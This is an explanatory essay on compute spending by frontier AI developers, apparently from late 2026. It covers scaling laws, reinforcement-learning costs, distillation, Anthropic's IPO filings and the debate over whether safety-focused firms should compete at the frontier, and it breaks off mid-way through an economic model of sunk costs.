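# Compute Spending Among Frontier AI Developers, and Whether Safety-Focused Firms Should Join the Race

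## What frontier developers spend on compute, and the question for safety-focused firms

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations, electric power or money, depending on the purpose. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. Compute is the largest expense for two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), and now costs tens of billions of dollars a year.

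Anthropic is also the best-known safety-focused entrant, meaning a new firm whose founders cite reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for starting it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, started it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI. Within five years it was buying compute on nearly the same scale as OpenAI. People who share the founders' worries disagree about whether such a firm should compete at the frontier at all, and much of the disagreement is about what competing costs.

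### What the money buys

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly feed the model data, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. This requires a vast number of multiplications and additions, which specialised chips carry out in parallel. Analysts compare fleets of different chips by converting them into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips alongside those from Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

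The chips sit in data centres, whose size the industry measures in gigawatts of electric power. *The finances of AI*, a running collection of data from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning such a site. Most of the money therefore goes into hardware that loses value as better chips arrive, and comparatively little into running it.

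OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), whereas Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' hardware. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore mostly rent, often under contracts that run for years. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion in the amended filing that Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) describes. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and they also rent it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and build models that compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

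Developers use compute for inference and for R&D. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. R&D compute covers all the work of developing models, including experiments, failed runs, generating artificial training data, and the large final training run that produces a released model. News reports about "the cost of training" a model usually cover only the final run, which leaves out most of the expense.

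### How much, and how fast it grows

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs have grown more slowly, at about 3.5-fold a year, mostly because computing has become cheaper. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is close to the growth in compute, but the two trends start in different years, so the match is partly coincidence. A 2024 estimate that training costs were growing 2.4-fold a year is now out of date.

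Those rates describe training runs, but a company's annual compute spending covers much more. Anthropic's figures are unusually solid because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. By 2025 it was spending $7.33 billion, about three times the 2024 figure and more than half of all its operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. If the fourth quarter matched the third, it would spend close to $29 billion in 2026, about four times the 2025 total. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's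 growth at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold.

OpenAI has published less, so its figures come from testimony, leaks and estimates. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a court in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, up from roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that $50 billion is about triple the 2025 budget, which puts 2025 at $16 billion or a little more. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which a journalist made public, showed total costs of $34 billion, and close to half of that, or about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. This comparison is rough because OpenAI also rents compute from others and may have paid Microsoft for other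 things, but it supports the estimate's order of magnitude.

The same growth can be measured in electric power, which does not depend on prices. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose even faster, about seventeenfold in the two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. At $38 billion a gigawatt, 1.9 gigawatts would cost more than $70 billion to build, which helps explain why a company as young as OpenAI rents its capacity.

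Five developers were operating at this level at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates, in H100-equivalents, were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either might have had the most compute. Epoch AI believes that most of the world's AI compute goes to uses other than frontier AI.

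OpenAI plans to spend even more. In February 2026, it was targeting roughly $600 billion in total compute spending through 2030, according to a source quoted by Reuters in Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes a later presentation that put computing and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Figures that a company shows to prospective investors deserve less trust than records of what it has spent, and the two totals may not cover exactly the same items. Still, a new competitor would have to plan for rivals spending on this scale.

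### Where the compute goes

Final training runs take up less than half of R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final training runs |
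|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese firms the R&D totals come from the listing documents, and Denain and Wu worked out the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each released model took to train:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

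Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for ordinary training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost, so the resulting shares have wide margins of error.

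MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one family of video models whose training cost is uncertain. Without it, the share drops to about 12%. The OpenAI figure is for 2024, before the company's compute grew several-fold. All three are shares of spending, and final runs would probably make up a larger share of operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully prepared final run does. None of these problems comes close to overturning the main result, which held for companies whose R&D budgets differed by a factor of more than twenty. An entrant that budgets only for one headline training run is accounting for perhaps a tenth to a quarter of what it will spend on developing models.

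The division between R&D and inference varies more. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion, or 27%, went on serving paying customers, compared with as much as 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. OpenAI spent more on R&D than on inference in 2024, but about half on each in 2025. Its inference spending rose fourfold in 2025, according to a report in The Information cited by Business Standard.

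Both splits are imperfect measures of priorities. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so scarcity as well as choice limited the serving share. Some computation is also hard to classify. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code, the computation is inference, but it counts as R&D in these accounts. The same difficulty arises with generating artificial training data and with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

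The split between inference and R&D matters because customers pay for inference, while R&D has to be funded up front. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, far more than the cost of serving its customers, and Tom's Hardware attributes the company's operating loss mainly to R&D. The pattern is starker at smaller developers. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff, according to Epoch AI, with revenue of $27 million.

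### The dispute in premises

Researchers who want to make AI safer, and who could raise the money to start a frontier developer, must decide whether to do that or something else. The case against starting one has four premises.

(1) *A frontier firm must spend at its rivals' scale.* Capability depends heavily on compute. Researchers describe this relation with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute, model size and data grow. A firm with a fraction of the leaders' compute will fall behind even if its researchers are excellent. Ideas leak from leaders to followers, but Epoch AI doubts that this could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. OpenAI has presented its compute advantage over Anthropic to investors as a reason to back it, Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

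(2) *One more well-funded competitor speeds everyone up.* Rivals respond to a new threat with larger budgets and earlier releases, which leave less time for testing. The new firm also brings in capital that might have gone elsewhere, trains staff who later move to other firms, and shows which methods work. On this view, its good intentions do not help, because competitors react to its products and prices.

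(3) *The need for money weakens safety commitments.* A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test, restrict, delay or pause a model under stated conditions. Such a promise is easy to keep until a delay would reduce revenue or alarm investors, and a firm that spends at frontier scale usually needs both. OpenAI was on course to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it took in, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Amodei argued the opposite about his own company on the day its shares began trading. He promised to "not bend to either business or political pressure" and said the new money made that promise easier to keep, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

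(4) *The safety gains do not require frontier training.* Researchers can study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. They can also test other companies' models, develop safeguards for those companies to adopt, or advise governments. This work costs a tiny fraction of a frontier budget and adds no competitor.

Those who favour entering offer three premises of their own.

(a) *The frontier advances anyway.* Several rich companies are already racing, and they will continue whether or not a safety-focused firm joins them. If it stayed out, the same models would arrive at about the same time, built by developers who care less about the dangers.

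(b) *Important safety research needs frontier models.* Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems, and some experiments require control over how a model is trained. An outsider who waits for a comparable open-weight model, or for a rival's permission to study its frontier model, may learn of a problem only after the frontier model is in wide use.

(c) *A leading firm can change what rivals and governments do.* If it shows that a precaution is affordable, customers may come to expect it from rivals. Officials drafting rules may also listen more closely to a company that builds the technology than to outside critics. That influence depends on staying near the front, so this premise commits the firm to a large budget.

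Some premises in the two lists are compatible. Premises (2) and (a) can both be partly true, since the frontier may advance without the entrant but some months sooner with it. The choice then depends on how many months sooner, and on what anyone could have done with that time. Premises (4) and (b) may each hold for different kinds of research, in which case the choice depends on which kind is more urgent. Premises (3) and (c) are more closely tied, because a firm cannot set an example with a promise it has dropped. Anyone who relies on (c) therefore has to believe that the firm will still keep its promise after raising the money.

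Premise (1) matters because it strengthens (2) and (3). A firm that could reach the frontier cheaply would provoke its rivals less and owe less to its investors. The expense alone is no reason to stay out, since many worthwhile things are expensive, but the dispute would be much less intense if (1) were false.

Entering the race is also a different decision from leaving it. Anthropic already has staff, customers and contracts, and if it withdrew, competitors could hire its staff and rent the chips it uses. A founder deciding in 2026 faces five established developers and a far higher cost of entry than Amodei did in 2021. An argument that justified founding Anthropic might therefore not justify founding a similar company now, and an argument against a new entrant isn't necessarily a reason for Anthropic to stop.

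## How compute turns into capability, and what can replace it

A frontier firm has to match its rivals' compute only if compute produces capability that the firm cannot get more cheaply another way. Researchers have measured compute's effect on capability most carefully in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. They know much less about how far better methods or copying rivals can replace compute.

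### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The team then fitted one formula to the models' final errors:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

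L is the model's error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

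Compute enters through a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations in the training run. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With C fixed, a bigger model leaves less compute for data. Minimising L under that constraint gives the best split:

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

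The last expression describes the reducible error, which is the part that more compute can remove. With the published exponents, its power is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.154, or 0.70, which cuts it by about 30%.

Chinchilla, the model the team built to test its results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives penalties of 0.083 for model size and 0.163 for data, for a reducible error of about 0.25 and a total error of 1.94. A run with ten times the compute, split optimally between parameters and data, would use about 200 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Its reducible error would be about 0.17 and its total error 1.86. The developer would pay ten times as much to lower the total error by 4%, and halving the reducible error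 would take about 90 times the compute.

Even small differences in error can go with large differences in ability. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute as Chinchilla. The formula puts Gopher's error less than 3% above Chinchilla's, yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. The comparison also shows that a developer can waste a great deal of compute by splitting it badly between model size and training data.

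Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later corrected the numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them poorly, partly because the original team had rounded the exponents. The fitting program had also stopped too early because the team averaged errors instead of summing them. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Exponents also vary with the kind of data, as *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found by fitting the same formula to 117 experiments on program code.

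| Fit | α | β | Cut in reducible error from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 34% |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.485 | 0.298 | 35% |

The corrections change the exchange rate only slightly. They also support Chinchilla's well-known advice to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas the original formula implied about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the advice held even though the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%.

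*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original data well but predicts worse the further it is extrapolated beyond the compute used for fitting. Frontier training runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so applying the 2022 numbers to them means extrapolating very far. Diminishing returns are well supported, but the exact percentage at today's scale is a guess.

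### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

The formula covers only pre-training, and it minimises error for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model. Developers often choose to train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it is cheaper to serve, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

A bigger change came in late 2024 with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers make them by applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model. Until then, most language models had used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for all later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training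 and $2 million of later training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of later training. The estimate is based on limited data and varies with the test.

This helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but did better on many tasks. The industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used a single pre-trained model, GPT-4o, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, by Epoch AI's count, although the largest runs were growing fivefold a year.

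For a while, a good reasoning model took much less compute to train than the old trend implied. Reinforcement learning has since become compute-intensive too. OpenAI increased the compute for it more than tenfold between o1 and o3, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model whose post-training used more compute than the pre-training of its base model.

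The returns also follow a different curve. In pre-training, every token supplies a correction. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens to earn a single score. Khatri and colleagues measured how often models solved held-out mathematics problems and found that the success rate R rose along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling:

$$R(C) = R_0 + (R_{\max} - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

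R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the gain, and another tenfold increase raises that to only 99%. A developer near the ceiling needs a better method or a better base model to improve much further, since more spending on the same ones achieves almost nothing.

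Reasoning also shifts cost from training to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that a developer pays to train a model once, but pays for the extra reasoning every time someone asks a hard question. The world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A firm that trained a frontier model cheaply would still need many chips to let large numbers of customers use it at full strength.

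### Why finding better methods takes compute

Discovering methods that save compute also takes compute, and most of the R&D compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai went to work other than final training runs. Experiments take so much compute because results from small models can be misleading. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement learning methods that looked better at small compute budgets did worse at large ones. They compared initial designs in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours, since some designs became unstable beyond that, and then tested the remaining designs for 16,000 chip-hours each. One improvement, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the ceiling on the success rate from 52% to 61%.

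The whole study took more than 400,000 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost $1.2 million, more than most university groups could spend on a single question. OpenAI's R&D compute budget for 2024, about $5 billion, would have paid for roughly 4,000 such studies. A firm with a tenth of the money can test perhaps a tenth as many ideas at the scale that matters, and will probably find fewer that work.

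Careful forecasting can help a developer get more from a small budget. The same researchers fitted their curve to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run and closely predicted the second half, so a developer can abandon a poor method early. Good judgement about what to try also helps. But a richer rival can use the same forecasts, hire equally good researchers and still test more.

Epoch AI argues that pushing GPT-5's later training further would have required more experiments than OpenAI had time or compute for, or training data that it did not yet have. Spending less on GPT-5's training run did not reduce OpenAI's research bill, and projections put its R&D compute spending at about $9 billion for 2025. Research now also uses a lot of inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month.

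### How far better methods replace compute

Gains in algorithmic efficiency are the main reason to doubt that spending is decisive. Using results from models published between 2012 and 2023, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

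On the central estimate, a firm with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget would reach the leader's present capability in about 27 months through better methods alone. The interval runs from 17 months to nearly four years. If chips also kept improving at the recent rate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, the central figure would fall to about 19 months. These estimates predate reasoning models, whose tenfold saving on pre-training arrived within about a year, so progress comes in jumps that the average doesn't show.

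A small firm may not get the full benefit of more efficient methods. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale experiments and earlier studies explained less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. If that pattern continues, the firms with the most compute will gain the most from new methods.

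Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which helps a follower reach the level the leader had reached earlier. But the leader can also adopt any method that becomes public. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods roughly ten times as efficient as the leader's to pass it, and would have to find them with fewer experiments.

### DeepSeek, distillation and open-weight models

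The best-known case of doing more with less compute is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024 with a stated training cost of about $5.6 million. That figure covers about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and doesn't reflect the cost of buying the chips.

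The number is believable for what it measures. DeepSeek later used 100,000 H800 hours of reinforcement learning to make a reasoning model, R1-Zero, and Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the pre-training compute. That implies that pre-training took about 2.7 million hours, which would have cost $5.3 million at the same rental rate. The reinforcement learning would have cost only $200,000.

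DeepSeek has not said what its experiments cost. If V3's final run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, roughly 10% to 23%, all of its R&D compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. That is several times the headline figure, but still very little by frontier standards. The headline figure was therefore a poor guide to what a new developer needs to raise, but DeepSeek did show that a skilled team could build a strong model for far less than the leaders were spending. DeepSeek's own tests compared V3 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. By the time V3 came out, OpenAI had moved on to its first reasoning models.

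Followers can also save through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. It gets the results of expensive training without repeating the search that led to them. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way, according to Denain and Wu.

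It is unclear how much MiniMax saved. A firm that copies should need fewer experiments, so a larger share of its R&D compute should go to final runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was about the same. Denain and Wu think three firms are too few to settle the question. Distillation is also limited because someone else must first train the better model, and that model's owner can block suspicious accounts or hide its reasoning.

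An open-weight model offers a more complete shortcut, because a firm can start from its finished parameters. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor says that 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into additional training. The model ranked third on a coding-agent index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor thus came close to the frontier in one valuable field without pre-training the base model itself. However, it is working with SpaceXAI to train its next model, which is much larger, from scratch with ten times the total compute.

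Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall, but the lag is longer in some fields. It found that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Such estimates depend on tests, and a developer that trains its models towards well-known tests can make them look closer to the frontier than customers would find them. But even if the overall lag were twice as long, most frontier capabilities would be widely available within a year, as Epoch AI expected in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

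### Last year's frontier and this year's

The four-month lag is much shorter than the 17 months or more that better methods alone would need to close a tenfold gap in compute. Open-weight developers also increase their own budgets and learn from the leaders, and some may distil the leaders' models. The short lag therefore doesn't prove that compute has stopped mattering, since it partly reflects how much the leaders' spending saves the developers behind them.

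A firm can reach last year's frontier for far less than the leaders spend. It can download a model near that level and adapt it for a particular use. Even pre-training a comparable model may cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars rather than tens of billions. The cost of reaching that level will keep falling as methods and chips improve.

Staying at this year's frontier is harder. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, or nearly 5 points every four months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the index, only 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in third. A firm four months behind would have trailed all three leading models. Those models belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025.

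Exact parity in compute does not seem necessary. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and in September its Claude Fable 5.1 still beat Astra on software engineering. Compute is not sufficient either, since Meta's laboratory had nearly as much as Anthropic but none of the three leading models. No developer has yet shown that it can stay at the general frontier for long with a tenth of its rivals' compute. A firm that intends to lead or stay level therefore has to spend within a factor of perhaps two or three of its rivals, unless it can do its work with models several months old.

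## Why a developer must match its rivals' spending

A developer must match its rivals' spending for commercial reasons, even though a firm several months behind the frontier can spend far less and still build models that are good enough for many purposes. More compute produces a better model, which wins customers. Revenue and a rising valuation then bring in capital, which the firm uses to reserve compute for its next model. A firm that spends less than its rivals falls behind at some point in this cycle, and then has less to spend on its next model.

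The fullest evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus, or Form S-1. Anthropic published it on 26 October 2026 and added most of the missing figures on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors can sue a company that hides a risk, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. Anthropic also had a reason to present its spending as unavoidable, because it wanted people to buy the shares. The accounts and contracts are therefore better evidence than the explanations that go with them.

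### A better model wins customers

Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply, with compute as the main limit, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A firm with less compute develops weaker models or releases them later, and it can serve fewer users. The gap may widen as models take over more of the research. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have Claude build its own successors, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

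A developer that releases models late loses revenue because models age quickly. Versions that Anthropic released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to a passage quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company told investors that new releases drive usage and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive.

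The 80% figure probably overstates the penalty for being late. Many customers move to a new version soon after it comes out, so a developer that releases often will earn most of its money from recent models even if its rivals stand still. A better test is what happens to revenue when a developer falls behind, and Anthropic's third quarter comes close to one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* reports that revenue jumped from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. In the third it still grew 47%, to $16.96 billion. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a "rough patch" in Claude's quality relative to competing models. Seasonal habits may also have contributed, and Understanding AI suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation.

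A longer gap would probably do more damage. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Five customers provided roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The short life of models also affects what counts as profit. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers. That figure leaves out R&D, and OnlyCFO argues that part of R&D spending is a cost of keeping existing revenue. Counting half of it that way, an arbitrary share, would reduce the margin to about 55%. The reasoning is sound, because a developer that stopped paying for new models would look very profitable for a few months and then probably lose much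 of its business.

Anthropic also warned, without estimating the size of the effect, that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" relative to rivals that accept no such limits, as quoted in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Safety work took 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express, so the research itself takes little away from model development. Holding back a finished model for two months would cost far more if most revenue comes from models less than six months old. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if safety research fell too far behind, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

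### Revenue and valuation bring in capital

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures that thezvi quotes from the prospectus, so it had used less than $10 billion of its investors' money on a net basis. That reserve helps reassure suppliers that a five-year-old company can honour contracts many times larger than its revenue.

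Anthropic's November listing came with a further $26 billion in private investment from AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Most of these companies make or sell hardware that Anthropic will end up paying for. They have much less reason to invest in a firm that places small orders.

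Investors watch growth closely. Yeni Safak reported that Anthropic's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, partly because of a slower third quarter. It was back at about $2 trillion when trading opened three weeks later, so one disappointing quarter did no lasting harm.

The terms of some of Anthropic's financing depend on its revenue. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may pay Broadcom, which supplies it with chips designed by Google, with up to $42 billion in notes that can convert into shares. The interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert at 15% below the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune. A developer whose sales fall behind would therefore pay more for the same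 chips.

### Capital reserves compute

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Tom's Hardware. When it runs short, it rents extra compute for short periods at a higher price per unit. A firm that orders too little therefore has to pay the higher price or turn customers away until more capacity arrives.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by a factor of two because they count different things. The latest total, $900.9 billion, comes from a 10 November amendment described in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

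| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Chip and server rentals agreed since late 2025 that Anthropic must pay for regardless of business conditions | Yeni Safak |
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in a confidential draft of the prospectus, including some that Anthropic can cancel | CNA |
| $782 billion to $807 billion | All the deals named in the October prospectus, a mixture of minimums, maximums and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
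| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases as of the 2 November amendment, without a further $150 billion to $175 billion that has no fixed amount | The National Law Review |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases as of the 10 November amendment | Observer |

The $518 billion total includes up to $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI, under agreements that Anthropic could largely cancel, and about $20 billion for AMD, where no amount was fixed. Without those two, it is about $414 billion, close to the $417 billion of firm obligations. The totals of about $900 billion are the best guide to what Anthropic has promised to pay, since the company compiled them. About half of that money is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and the rest is due by 2045.

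### Why a larger market may not make room for more firms

Some industries have only a few suppliers, each with a large budget, even when the market is booming. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money a firm cannot get back by leaving the market. Sutton called a sunk cost exogenous when technology fixes its size, as when every producer needs one plant of a certain scale. He called it endogenous when firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make buyers prefer their product.

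In a simple version of his model, buyers spend a total of S on the product, and N equally good firms each earn S/N² before paying their sunk cost F. Firms enter until that profit only just covers F. If F is fixed, the number of firms is

$$N = \sqrt{S/F}$$

so a market four times as large supports twice as many firms. Now let each firm choose its quality u, at a cost that rises with quality as F = F₀u^γ. The exponent γ is roughly the percentage by which costs rise when quality improves by 1%. Each firm raises its quality until a further improvement would no longer pay for itself. Combining that condition with free entry gives

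$$\frac{(N-1)^2}{N} = \frac{\gamma}{2}, \qquad F = \frac{S}{N^2}$$

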